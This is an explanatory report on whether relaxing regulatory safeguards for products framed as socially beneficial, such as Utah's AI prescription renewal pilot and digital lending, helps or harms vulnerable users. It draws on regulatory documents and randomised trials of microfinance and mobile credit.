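# Relaxing Safeguards for Socially Beneficial AI Uses: What the Evidence Shows

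## What it means to relax safeguards for a beneficial use

Relaxing a safeguard for a socially beneficial use means exempting a product from a rule that similar products must meet, on the grounds that it will reach people who don't have access to one now. Lenders have asked governments for these exemptions for years, and makers of AI systems now do too.

One such request came from Doctronic, a company whose AI chatbot renews prescriptions. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Doctronic's proposal to the state of Utah is included as a schedule in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In it, the company noted that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of their area, and that some rural counties have no providers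 at all. It offered to let its AI handle renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a clinician had already prescribed, and argued that such a routine task could "be subject to lower regulatory scrutiny". The parties signed in October 2025, and the service opened the following January.

In a letter, the state's own medical board asked officials to suspend the programme (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board wrote that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement, because the dose may need changing, or the patient may have developed side effects or started a drug that interacts with the one being refilled. It said that without this check, patients may spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

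Supporters and critics of automatic prescription renewal were both thinking of patients with no doctor nearby. These patients gain the most from automatic renewal, but they also have nobody else to notice when a renewal is a mistake. The question is whether relaxing safeguards in this way increases harm to the vulnerable people it is meant to help.

### Terms

A *safeguard* is a rule, review, or technical limit meant to prevent harm to users. Examples include licensing, disclosure, limits on data use, and *human review*, in which a qualified person checks a specific AI output before it affects the user.

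An *exemption* is any arrangement that frees a product from a safeguard others must meet. It can be narrow. Doctronic's covers professional licensing and parts of Utah's telehealth law, but the company must still obey privacy and disclosure law, and a patient who is harmed can still sue.

*Benefit framing* means presenting a product as inclusion, access or public good when asking for an exemption or for trust. The term doesn't imply bad faith, since the framing may well be accurate, and governments use it as readily as companies do. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* lists better patient care and lower costs among the aims of regulatory relief. Officials were more cautious about lending the state's reputation to the company, and the agreement bars Doctronic from mentioning the arrangement in advertising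 without written approval.

A *vulnerable user* is a person who, because of poverty, illness, age or lack of alternatives, is more likely to suffer harm or less able to absorb or contest it. A person can be vulnerable without facing a higher risk of harm. If two borrowers are equally likely to be wrongly charged, but the charge would cause only one to miss the rent, that borrower is more vulnerable.

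### The forms an exemption takes

A statutory carve-out is an exception that a legislature writes into law, and it lasts until a later legislature removes it. In November 2026, Utah officials posted draft language for a partial carve-out from malpractice law. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output would be presumed to have met the standard of care, unless the system had shown some sign that could have let a careful clinician spot the mistake. Patients could rebut the presumption in court, and it would not protect the hospital or the developer.

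A time-limited waiver suspends a specific requirement for a set period. One example is Utah's *regulatory mitigation agreement*, a contract that adjusts or suspends a specific state rule for one AI product. Utah normally requires telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Its agreement with Doctronic exempts the company's AI from this requirement for twelve months, with one possible extension of up to twelve more.

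In a *regulatory sandbox*, a regulator lets chosen firms test a product on real users under relaxed rules, for a limited time and under supervision. CGAP, which works on financial services for poor people, describes the sandbox in *Regulation for Inclusive Digital Finance* as a tool for producing evidence from live tests before a regulator adjusts the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* lists the usual features, including a vetting process, small groups of firms, a test lasting three months to two years, and often a final report. Kenya's Capital Markets Authority, for example, runs a sandbox that covers automated investment advice. Utah combines two forms, because its programme is a sandbox and each contract it issues is a waiver.

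A *no-action letter* is a regulator's written statement that it does not intend to enforce a given rule against a named firm for a described product. In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced its first, for the online lending platform Upstart, whose automated model judged applicants partly on their education and employment history. Bureau staff said they did not currently intend to recommend action over the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, and Upstart agreed to report regularly on its lending. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues First No-Action Letter to Online Lender Using Alternative Data* (2017) noted that the Bureau stressed the letter was not a waiver or a safe harbour. The law still applied to Upstart, but this one agency was less likely to enforce it.

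With stated non-enforcement, a regulator makes a similar promise for a whole class of products, so firms don't have to apply individually. During the COVID-19 emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on digital devices for treating psychiatric disorders. Muoio, in *FDA*, an article for the trade outlet MobiHealthNews, reported that makers could release these devices without a 510(k) submission, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency wanted patients to be able to get treatment at home without visiting a clinic.

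Finally, a safeguard may not apply to a product because nobody extended the rule to cover it. Kenya's phone-based lenders grew before regulation covered them. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Publication of Regulations for Digital Credit Providers and Commencement of their Supervision* (2022) calls them "previously unregulated" and cites public concern about predatory practices as the reason for the new rules of March 2022. By July 2026, the central bank had licensed 252 lenders and received more than 800 applications, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

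The legal form of an exemption affects what evidence is available later. A firm in a sandbox or with a no-action letter typically must give the regulator data, so these exemptions produce performance figures, compiled by the firm itself. When a use is exempt only because of a gap in the law, no firm has to apply or report, and the record consists largely of complaints. Supervised exemptions will therefore tend to look better in the records than gaps do, even where the harm is the same.

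### Four claims and how to test them

Arguments about exemptions often slide between four claims, each of which needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The product helps on average | People with the product against similar people without it |
| The product could not exist without the exemption | What firms offer where the rule is lifted against what they offer where it binds |
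| The exemption caused the harm seen | The product without the rule against the same product with the rule |
| The benefit framing made the exemption looser | The terms a regulator grants under an access label against the terms for an equally risky product under a different label |

Suppose that 1,000 patients in a rural county take long-term medicines, and that without an AI service 20 of them are seriously harmed each year, mostly because they run out. With AI renewals that a doctor checks, the number is 12. With AI renewals that nobody checks, it is 15. A company offering the unchecked service can truthfully say that it prevents serious harm to five patients a year, and a critic can truthfully say that the missing check causes serious harm to three. Whose argument is stronger depends on whether anyone would have offered the checked service. If paying doctors would have made it too expensive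 to offer, the relevant comparison is between 20 and 15.

The average can also hide new harms. A fall from 20 to 15 could mean that nine people escape harm while four others, who would have been fine under the old system, are now harmed. Some people may be more likely than others to be among those four. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical board, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous for a patient who has since developed a stomach ulcer.

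Most of the data that companies publish concerns whether the product helps. The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* reports Upstart's comparison of its own model with a hypothetical one that used traditional credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, with average annual interest rates 16% lower. Upstart ran the simulations, and the CFPB did not replicate them. Even if accurate, the results measure access to loans, not whether the extra borrowers were better off for having borrowed. They also don't show the effect of the no-action letter, which would require comparing Upstart's lending with and without it.

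Whether an exemption was necessary depends partly on price. Doctronic was already selling video visits with licensed physicians for $39 when it applied. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July 2026 that human doctors reviewed every refill order in the pilot's opening phase, so the service can operate with human review. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports a price of $4 per renewal, and nobody has shown whether a company could keep paying for that review at that price. Needing an exemption to keep a product cheap is different from needing one to offer it at all, though the difference may not matter to a patient with very little money.

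Showing that an exemption caused harm requires knowing how well the safeguard worked while it was in force, and the parties in Utah disagree about this. The medical board describes each refill as a reassessment. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. If the company is right about ordinary practice, lifting the rule removes less protection than the board supposes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses the same issue. Before deciding whether to require the pilot to have access to a patient's full health record, the state looked at how much information clinicians normally have when they renew.

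The claim about framing is the hardest to test because the programmes select firms that argue their products are beneficial. The CFPB reserved its no-action letters for products that offered "the potential for significant consumer benefit" and faced real legal uncertainty. Sandbox applicants may also have to show that they work in a sector of public interest. A programme that admits only firms with a benefit argument offers no comparison group. The documents don't resolve the question either. In Doctronic's proposal, the sentence requesting lower scrutiny cites low risk, but the surrounding pages focus on the shortage of rural doctors, so readers can't tell which argument persuaded the state. A clean test might randomly assign officials to review the same application with or without the access argument, then compare the conditions they set.

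### Three study designs

In a *randomised trial*, researchers decide by chance who gets a product, for instance by holding a lottery among loan applicants. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute later differences to the product. Few regulators would decide at random who keeps a legal protection, so trials tend to test products rather than exemptions.

A *regression discontinuity* study compares what happens to people just above and just below a cut-off. If a lender approves everyone with a credit score of 600 or more, applicants at 601 and 599 are nearly identical except that only the first group gets the loan. The results apply to people near the cut-off but may not apply to those far below it, who are often more vulnerable.

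A *natural experiment* is an event outside the researchers' control that affects some people and not similar others, such as one state lifting a rule that its neighbour keeps. Comparing the two states is reliable only to the extent that they would otherwise have followed the same trend. Since governments create most exemptions, natural experiments are usually the most promising way to learn whether an exemption caused harm. But if a country brings all its lenders under new rules at once, there is no unaffected group, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of everything else that changed in the same months.

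Complaints, audits and incident reports generally have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of a harm would have occurred with the rule in place. They can establish that the harm happened and how, which may be reason enough to act if it is severe.

### Why lending evidence comes into it

Exemptions for AI products are too recent for anyone to have followed their users for years, but lending has a much longer record and resembles the AI cases in several ways. *Digital credit*, which means small, short-term loans that people apply for and receive by phone, usually relies on an automated system to decide who gets the money. Its customers are often poor, and it can grow very fast. The Central Bank of Kenya said it intervened partly because mobile lending had grown recently. Lenders and their supporters have also made the inclusion argument directly to regulators. In explaining the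 background to its first no-action letter, the CFPB cited an estimate that 26 million Americans had no credit history and another 19 million had histories too old or too thin for most scoring models.

Regulatory sandboxes, one tool for relaxing rules, began in financial technology with the United Kingdom's in 2015. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide, including 31 national sandboxes that focus on AI.

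Loans and AI prescription renewals differ enough to limit what carries over from one to the other. A loan can hurt a borrower even when it works as designed, because the borrower has to repay it, whereas an AI renewal does harm mainly when the output is wrong. A lender can also see missed payments in its own accounts, while a patient who bleeds may go to a hospital that never tells the software company. Doctronic's agreement requires it to report the adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". AI systems are also less stable objects of study than loans, because a generative model can give different answers to the same input, and its developer may replace it before researchers finish measuring it.

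Lending is therefore a better guide to how firms and regulators behave when a fast-growing, lightly supervised product reaches poor customers than to how much harm, or what kind, an AI product will cause.

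## Why lighter rules could help vulnerable users, and why they could harm them

### The cost of protecting a small customer

Many safeguards cost a firm about the same per customer, however small the transaction. Suppose a lender must spend $1.50 per loan to check the applicant's identity, send a price disclosure and keep a record. On a $20 loan with a $2 fee, that leaves 50 cents to cover everything else. If one borrower in 40 fails to repay the $20, the losses use up that 50 cents. On a $2,000 loan with a $200 fee, the same $1.50 is less than 1% of the fee. A lender under this rule will probably charge small borrowers more or stop lending to them.

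Lenders need to charge higher interest rates on smaller loans to cover their costs. Chen and Elliehausen (2020), in *The Cost Structure of Consumer Finance Companies*, used a Federal Reserve survey of American lenders to estimate the annual rate a lender needs to break even. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's summary, *Fed article finds higher interest rates necessary for continued availability* (2020), the break-even rate in 2015 was about 104% on a $594 loan and about 61% on a $1,187 loan. At 36%, a commonly suggested legal maximum, a loan had to be about $2,530 for the lender to break even. These costs include wages, premises and debt collection as well as compliance, so the estimates don't show how much lifting any particular rule would save a lender.

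American reformers faced this problem a century ago. State laws capped interest below what it cost to make small cash loans, so illegal lending grew, and some of it was abusive. The Russell Sage Foundation first backed charitable and cooperative lenders, but they couldn't attract enough capital. Chen and Elliehausen recount that the foundation then helped draft a model law, completed in 1916, that raised the cap to 42% a year for small lenders that took a licence and accepted state regulation.

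Supervision can also change whom a lender serves. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2011), in *Does Regulatory Supervision Curtail Microfinance Profitability and Outreach?*, studied 245 providers of microfinance (small loans to poor households). Profit-oriented lenders that faced regular government inspections were about as profitable as those that didn't, but they made larger loans and lent less to women. Less commercially focused lenders tended to keep making small loans and lending to women, and to accept lower profits.

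This is fairly good evidence that oversight can harm small borrowers, but it has limits. The inspections were meant to protect depositors and the financial system, not borrowers. Governments also don't choose at random which lenders to inspect. Cull and colleagues adjusted for this statistically but had no data on the same lenders before and after supervision began.

The same arithmetic applies to AI services that rely on human review. A doctor needs as long to check a renewal for a cheap pill as for an expensive one, and a few minutes of a doctor's time could cost more than the $4 Doctronic charges for a renewal.

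### Outdated rules and slow decisions

A rule written for an older method can block a product without preventing the harm it targets. For example, a law might require lenders to hand each borrower a printed price sheet in a branch. A lender that operates only through an app couldn't comply, even if a clear screen would inform the borrower just as well. The law also wouldn't stop an app from copying the borrower's contact list.

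Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor quoted in Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), makes a similar point about AI. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Ringe argued in 2023 that parts of the act were already out of date. He thinks a sandbox can adjust much faster. But an outdated rule is a reason to write a better one, and an exemption may simply leave a gap in its place.

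Delay also harms people. In the invented rural county described earlier, even the unchecked AI service spares five patients a year serious harm, so five more patients are seriously harmed for each year a regulator spends deciding. They can't complain about the delay because they won't know that the service would have spared them.

A protective rule can burden people by cutting off their access to a service. Dasgupta and Mason (2025), in *The Effect of Liquidity Constraints on Labor Supply*, found that caps on interest rates shut some American consumers out of cash loans, and that they responded by working about 0.4 hours more a week and taking less personal leave. The extra earnings were less than the amount of many small loans, which suggests that people also found other ways to cope. The study does not show whether the loans would have left these people better off.

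### How lighter rules could cause harm

Lifting a price disclosure rule can make the whole market worse, because the rule protects honest lenders as well as borrowers. For example, two phone lenders might each offer $20 for a month. One charges $2 and says so. The other advertises a $1 fee, then adds a $2 processing charge deep in the terms, where a borrower who needs money within minutes is unlikely to look. People who compare the advertisements will choose the $1 offer and pay $3. The honest lender must then hide part of its own price or lose customers.

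The World Bank's guidance on digital credit cites 2017 surveys in which a fifth of digital borrowers in Kenya and a quarter in Tanzania reported poor transparency. Borrowers who reported it were more likely to repay late or default. Hidden charges could explain this, but people who struggled to repay may also be more likely to recall the terms as unclear.

Lenders may also ignore a customer's other debts. Suppose a borrower can spare $30 at the end of the month, and three lenders each offer $20 for a $2 fee. Each lender sees a debt of $22, which looks affordable. The borrower owes $66 in total, and may take a fourth loan to repay the first. The World Bank calls this loan stacking, and lists skipped meals, sold belongings and unpaid school fees among the possible signs of over-indebtedness. Multiple borrowing was part of the microfinance crisis in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh.

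A lender has limited reason to prevent this, because it loses only its own loan and may lose nothing if it collects first. A shared credit register can help, but only if nearly all lenders report to it. Exempting a few makes it less reliable for everyone else. A prescription service has a similar problem if it can't see what other clinicians have prescribed.

Customers normally punish a bad firm by leaving it. Someone with only one willing lender, or no doctor within reach, can't leave and may not complain about a mistake for fear of losing the service. Allen uses the term "predatory inclusion" for products that reach excluded communities but exploit them.

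Lighter rules for products labeled as beneficial can attract the wrong firms. Suppose a regulator waives a safety review for any lender that describes its product as financial inclusion. Any lender can make that claim at almost no cost, so the regulator learns almost nothing from it. The waiver saves a lender whose product would have passed only the cost of the review, but it lets a lender whose product would have failed stay in business. Lenders with bad products therefore have the most reason to apply, and the applicants may be riskier than lenders in general. Economists call this adverse selection. A regulator can counter it with conditions that cost a bad firm more than a good one, such as a duty to refund every customer the product harms.

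Allen argues that financial technology firms often make their profits by citing innovation to justify departing from consumer protection rules that others must follow.

Officials can make the problem worse if their superiors judge them on how many people a programme reaches. User numbers are available within weeks, but harm may take years to appear. According to Allen, the independent research on financial sandboxes has focused on outcomes for firms, such as funding and patents. Allen also warns that regulators can become cheerleaders for the firms they admit, a form of regulatory capture. An ordinary approval office has nearly the opposite incentive, because the public blames it for harm from products it approved and seldom for harm from delay. Whether a regulator is too lenient or too strict may depend largely on how its superiors measure its performance.

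### Moral licensing

Psychologists use the term *moral licensing* for the idea that doing a good deed makes a person feel entitled to do a bad one later. If this is right, employees who believe they are helping the poor might feel freer to cut corners when serving them.

The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested a version of this idea at work. They hired more than 3,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe images, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*. The workers didn't know they were in a study. They received 10% of their pay in advance, according to Quartz's *Employees at socially conscious companies are more likely to lie*, and the firm still paid them for images they marked as illegible. So they could cheat by keeping the advance and not finishing, or by marking readable images as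 unreadable.

In a 2017 working paper, workers who read that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education programmes were 20% more likely to cheat than workers who read no such message. When the message described the gift as made on the workers' behalf, the number of cheaters was 30% higher. The version published in 2021, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, covers more than 1,500 workers and reports that 24% more of them shirked. These are all relative increases, so if 100 workers in 1,000 would have shirked anyway, a 24% increase means 124.

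The result may depend on the message's exact wording. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, point out that the working paper's main effects were statistically significant only when the message included the phrase "on behalf of all workers". Their own experiment found the opposite effect. They hired 697 people on the same marketplace to make five market research calls each, and secretly owned all the phone numbers, so they knew who had really called. Some workers read that the firm gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold. On average, these workers made 0.37 fewer false reports of calls than the others. The message had no effect on false claims for bonuses, which were a more serious lie.

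*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2022) reports a later experiment in which stating a company's values again reduced misconduct, but the effect mostly disappeared when the firm also told workers it was monitoring them. Monitoring alone reduced misconduct too, so the result is not an argument against supervision.

Larger replications have also found weaker evidence for moral licensing. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, note that several large replications found a much smaller effect than earlier reviews had, or none. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random selection of published studies online with larger samples. Licensing had appeared in 73% of the original findings but appeared in only 8% of the replications. In another 20% of the replications, good behaviour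 led to more good behaviour, and the rest showed no clear effect.

A possible explanation is that moral licensing depends on having an audience. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a 2025 analysis of 115 experiments, found a moderate effect when other people were watching and essentially none when nobody was, after correcting for publication bias. A firm's claim to serve the poor is public, so the effect might apply to firms, but the experiments measured how individuals behave. List and Momeni's workers were also cheating their employer, not customers. Moral licensing is therefore weak support for the view that framing a use as beneficial leads to harm. Adverse selection is another reason for the same worry, and it assumes only ordinary self-interest.

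### Small gains and rare, severe losses

Suppose an exemption brings a product to 10,000 new users. Each gains $30, or $300,000 in total. But 50 of them (0.5%) also lose $10,000 each through a run of debts or a medical error. Those losses total $500,000, so the users as a group are $200,000 worse off.

Most ways of checking on the product would miss this. In a satisfaction survey, 199 in 200 users could truthfully say they had gained. The true average, a loss of $20 per person, would reveal the problem, but a small study may not measure it accurately. Researchers who follow 500 randomly chosen users should expect two or three severe losses, but there is about a 29% chance that they will see one or none, and then their sample will show a net gain. A study that ends before the losses occur will always show a gain.

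The answer also depends heavily on the rate of severe loss, as the table shows.

| Share of users with a severe loss | People affected | Total losses | Net result for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | $100,000 | $200,000 gain |
| 0.3% | 30 | $300,000 | No gain or loss |
| 0.5% | 50 | $500,000 | $200,000 loss |
| 1% | 100 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 loss |

The total benefit can be positive even when the harm to some users is unacceptable. At 0.1%, ten people lose $10,000 each while thousands of others gain $30 each, and a poor household may never recover from a loss that size. A levy of $10 per user would repay all ten in full and still leave every user $20 ahead, but no levy could compensate a patient who dies from a drug interaction.

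A safeguard that costs $10 per user and cuts the rate of severe loss from 0.5% to 0.1% would make the product worth offering. If users bear the cost, they gain $20 each, or $200,000 in total, against losses of $100,000. If the safeguard costs $35 instead, nobody will use the product, but that is still better than the net loss of $200,000 from offering it without the safeguard. If the rate of severe loss was only 0.1% to begin with, requiring the same $35 safeguard eliminates a net benefit of $200,000 and protects very few people. A regulator can find out which situation it faces only by measurement.

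## What trials of small loans show about benefit and harm

Economists have been measuring the effects of small loans on poor households for about two decades, often with a lender's help. Earlier studies cover microfinance, while more recent ones look at digital credit, where loans are usually smaller, faster and more expensive.

### Microfinance

In 2015 the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman brought together six randomised trials of microfinance, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. In five of the countries, researchers randomly chose the villages or neighbourhoods where lenders would offer loans. In Bosnia they chose randomly among individual applicants whom the lender would normally have turned down. In *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019) quote the overall conclusion that microfinance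 had "modestly positive, but not transformative, effects". In Morocco, for instance, people with access to loans earned more from their own businesses and less from wages, and their total income hardly changed.

Average effects from six separate trials are a weak guide to what would happen in a seventh country. The economist Rachael Meager therefore pooled the microfinance trials in a statistical model that estimates both the effect in each place and how much the effects differ between places. In *Understanding the average effect of microcredit*, Meager reports that the average effects were small and uncertain.

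A small average effect could still hide households that the loans ruined. In *Aggregating Distributional Treatment Effects*, Meager (2022) looked for them by ranking households by profit, separately for those with and without access to loans, and comparing the two groups at each percentile. Meager found effects close to zero, with little uncertainty, from the 5th percentile to the 75th. Near the top, the effects were large but very uncertain, so a minority of households may have done much better. Some individual trials had found losses at certain percentiles, but the pattern differed from one trial to the next.

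This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to some families. If loans cut one family's monthly profit from $50 to $10 and raise a neighbour's from $10 to $50, the two lines look the same, even though the first family has lost most of its income. The estimate is also imprecise for the bottom 5%. Measuring profit also leaves out some of the ways debt hurts people, since a family that takes a child out of school to make a repayment may earn as much as before.

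Bharadwaj and colleagues mention a trial by Karlan and Zinman in the Philippines in which people borrowed more, but their business activity and well-being fell. The loans did help them cope with risk.

### Access to digital loans

Researchers have followed people who gained access to digital credit in three African countries. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied M-Shwari in Kenya, a loan from a commercial bank and the phone company Safaricom. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial with a lending app in Nigeria. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) examines Kutchova, a loan that the phone company Airtel offers in Malawi with a local bank.

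| | Kenya | Nigeria | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical loan | $4.80 | $15 (first loan) | $1.40 |
| Charge | 7.5% for 30 days | 15–22% a month, usually for 28 days | 10% for 15 days |
| Simple annual rate | 91% | 195–287% | 243% |
| Late charge | 7.5% of the balance for 30 more days | None | 12.5% after 15 days, 10% more after 30 |
| People surveyed | 4,136 | 1,618 | About 4,000 |
| Time from access to survey | 18 to 24 months | About 3 months | About 9 months for most |

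The annual rates are simple interest, so Malawi's 10% fee for 15 days becomes 10% × 365 ÷ 15, or about 243%. Even a very high rate adds little money to loans this small. A borrower in Malawi who repays a typical loan on time pays a 14-cent fee.

The Kenyan bank that offers M-Shwari loans gives every new customer a credit score based on phone and mobile money records, and lends straight away only to those above a cut-off. Customers never see their scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to compare people within about ten points of the cut-off. About 30% of those just below it had taken an M-Shwari loan, and the share was 24 percentage points higher among those just above it. The extra loans did not replace borrowing from other sources.

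Nearly 90% of the people surveyed had suffered a setback in the previous six months, such as an illness or a lost job. Among those just below the cut-off, 68% had given up some expense as a result, and the share was 6.3 percentage points lower among those just above it. The researchers found no effect on savings or assets, and no sign that interest took up a larger share of household spending.

Access to small loans therefore seems to have helped some Kenyans through a bad month, but it is unclear how many. Björkegren and colleagues cite a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from under half a point to about 12 points. Many customers below the cut-off also qualified later by saving with the bank. The comparison is therefore between earlier and later access, which probably makes any benefit or harm look smaller than it was.

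The Nigerian trial included people whom a lender would usually refuse. The app approved half of 46,937 new applicants whatever their credit score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its normal threshold to the rest. For applicants below the threshold, automatic approval raised borrowing from the app by about $30 over three months and reduced borrowing from friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.281 standard deviations, mainly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another.) For comparison, Björkegren and colleagues cite a review in which cash transfers improved mental health by 0.105 standard deviations on average, though the transfers were worth many times more than these loans.

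The researchers found no significant effect on income, spending or the ability to cope with emergencies, and they could rule out large positive or negative effects. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern. The gain in well-being looked larger for unemployed people and those with low credit scores. This would matter a great deal for an argument about vulnerable users, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned to test them.

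In a second part of the trial, the app varied the first loan offer at random between about $3 and $35, and the amount had no significant effect on well-being. It's odd that a few dollars would improve people's mood so much when larger loans didn't measurably help more. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit may come from the security of knowing they can borrow again.

The timing of the survey is another possible explanation. When the researchers called, borrowers had yet to repay 46% of the credit they had received, so many had benefited from the money without yet bearing the full cost of repayment. The researchers invited all 46,937 applicants by text message, and their analysis covers the roughly 3% who agreed and completed a call. They adjusted for the slightly different response rates in the two groups, but no adjustment can correct the results if the people in the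 worst trouble with their debts were also the least willing to talk about them.

In Malawi, Brailovskaya and colleagues again compared people on either side of a credit score cut-off. About a third of those just above it took a loan, and average borrowing was around $2 over nine months. People just above the cut-off were 12 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with their financial well-being than those just below, of whom 55% were satisfied. The researchers found no effect on a broader index of financial security, and their estimates for debt and savings were too imprecise to be of much use.

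If the borrowers were the only people whose answers changed, roughly one in three of them went from dissatisfied to satisfied over a few dollars, which is hard to believe. Some of the difference is probably due to chance or the comfort of having a loan available.

The same study shows that the lender, Airtel, treated its customers badly. Its published terms gave a late fee of 2.5%, but it charged 12.5% once a loan was 15 days old. Someone who paid minutes after the deadline owed 22.5% for 15 days, an annual rate of about 548%. The screens for requesting a loan didn't mention late fees. Customers could learn the real figure only from a text message that arrived about a day before the loan was due, and the researchers discovered it only when they analysed Airtel's loan records.

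Borrowers repaid 38% of loans in full and on time, and 47% in full but late. They repaid 4% only in part and never repaid the other 11%. For about a fifth of the loans not repaid on time, the borrower had enough money in the account when the loan fell due. Airtel added the late fee and then took the payment from the account.

Only 29% of borrowers knew the exact fee for a loan, and fewer than half knew there was a late fee. Even so, 90% said they liked the product, and only 12% regretted a loan. High satisfaction is weak evidence of safety when customers don't know what they are paying. It is also weak evidence that an AI prescription service is safe, because a patient may be happy with a quick renewal of a drug that is no longer safe to take.

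The people who paid the most in late fees were generally not the poorest. They tended to be younger and better educated, and Brailovskaya and colleagues think they used the loans for convenience and gave the terms little attention. This is evidence against assuming that the poorest customers always bear most of the cost, although the same fee still hurts a poor borrower more.

### Information and delay

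A few researchers have changed how a loan works rather than who can get one, which comes closer to testing a safeguard. Brailovskaya and colleagues ran a randomised trial of financial education among 26,467 newly eligible Kutchova customers. One group received text messages about the loan terms and an automated phone lesson of about 15 minutes, which covered the fees, the due date and the risk of default, and suggested alternatives such as using savings. Other customers received only the text messages, a short call that just mentioned the product, or nothing.

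The lesson raised the share of customers who knew about the 10% fee by 18 percentage points, from about 30%, even though only around half of the group took it. The text messages alone had no measurable effect on what people knew.

But the lesson also led people to borrow more. Over nine months, the share who took a loan rose by 1.9 percentage points from about 41%, and the total borrowed rose by about 9%. Because on-time repayment did not improve significantly, the extra borrowing raised the share who had ever defaulted by 1.6 percentage points from 19.7%.

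About 65% of those who took the lesson said it made them think the loans were cheaper than they had supposed. They had some reason to, because the researchers told them the late fee was 2.5%, the figure in Airtel's published terms. Brailovskaya and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since most people hadn't known about any late fee. The effects on borrowing and default are also modest, and they narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

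In the United States, by contrast, Bertrand and Morse found that giving people information about payday loans reduced borrowing. Americans may have had cheaper ways to borrow. In Malawi, where cheap credit is scarce, a clear price may have made the loan look like a good deal. Disclosure may still be worth requiring, since people are entitled to know what they will pay, but a regulator shouldn't count on it to reduce debt.

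Delaying loans had a more promising effect in Mexico. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023), in *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, studied 11,512 loans from an online lender that charged up to 479% a year. The lender advertised money within minutes but sent out approved loans in batches, two to four times a day. Applying just after a batch closed, rather than just before, roughly doubled the wait, adding almost ten hours. Borrowers didn't know about the batches, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The extra wait reduced defaults by 5.6 percentage points, or 21%.

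Burlando and colleagues think the delay changed how borrowers spent the money. It didn't work by letting people back out, because they could rarely cancel once the lender had approved them. The effect came mainly from married borrowers whose loans arrived the next day. Some may have talked to their spouses in the meantime, or decided not to gamble the money.

The researchers did not measure well-being. A borrower who needed medicine that night also had to wait, and might have been worse off despite repaying on time. Borrowers would know about an official waiting period, unlike an unexpected delay, and could turn to a faster, unlicensed lender. But the delay increased the lender's profit per loan, so this safeguard might cost a lender nothing.

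Other protections, such as easier repayment schedules, can reduce borrowers' anxiety but increase defaults. Björkegren and colleagues cite an Indian trial in which microfinance clients who repaid monthly instead of weekly were 51% less likely to feel worried, tense or anxious about repaying. Burlando and colleagues cite another trial in which a grace period before repayments began raised the default rate by 370%. A lender with losses like that would have to charge more or lend to fewer people.

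### Mild averages and reports of misconduct

On average, digital credit has not made borrowers better off economically, but it has made them feel modestly better, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*. The article summarises a 2024 review by the organisation and the Center for Effective Global Action (CEGA) at the University of California, Berkeley. None of the studies that could establish cause and effect found harm to the average borrower. Blumenstock, Park and Robinson also found no statistically significant negative effects in their review, though Blumenstock had worked on the Nigerian study and Robinson on the Malawian one.

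The CEGA review also gathered descriptive evidence of rising debt stress, hidden prices, overcharging and abusive debt collection. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* cites a report that credit bureaus had negative listings for 3.2 million Kenyans by 2020, and that most of the defaults involved mobile loans. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of these people would have defaulted on some other debt, but the listings may make it harder for them to borrow in future.

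These two bodies of evidence are compatible. In Malawi, the same researchers found overcharging but no harm to the average borrower, largely because the sums were so small. An extra 10% on a $1.40 loan is 14 cents, which a survey about financial well-being would be unlikely to pick up.

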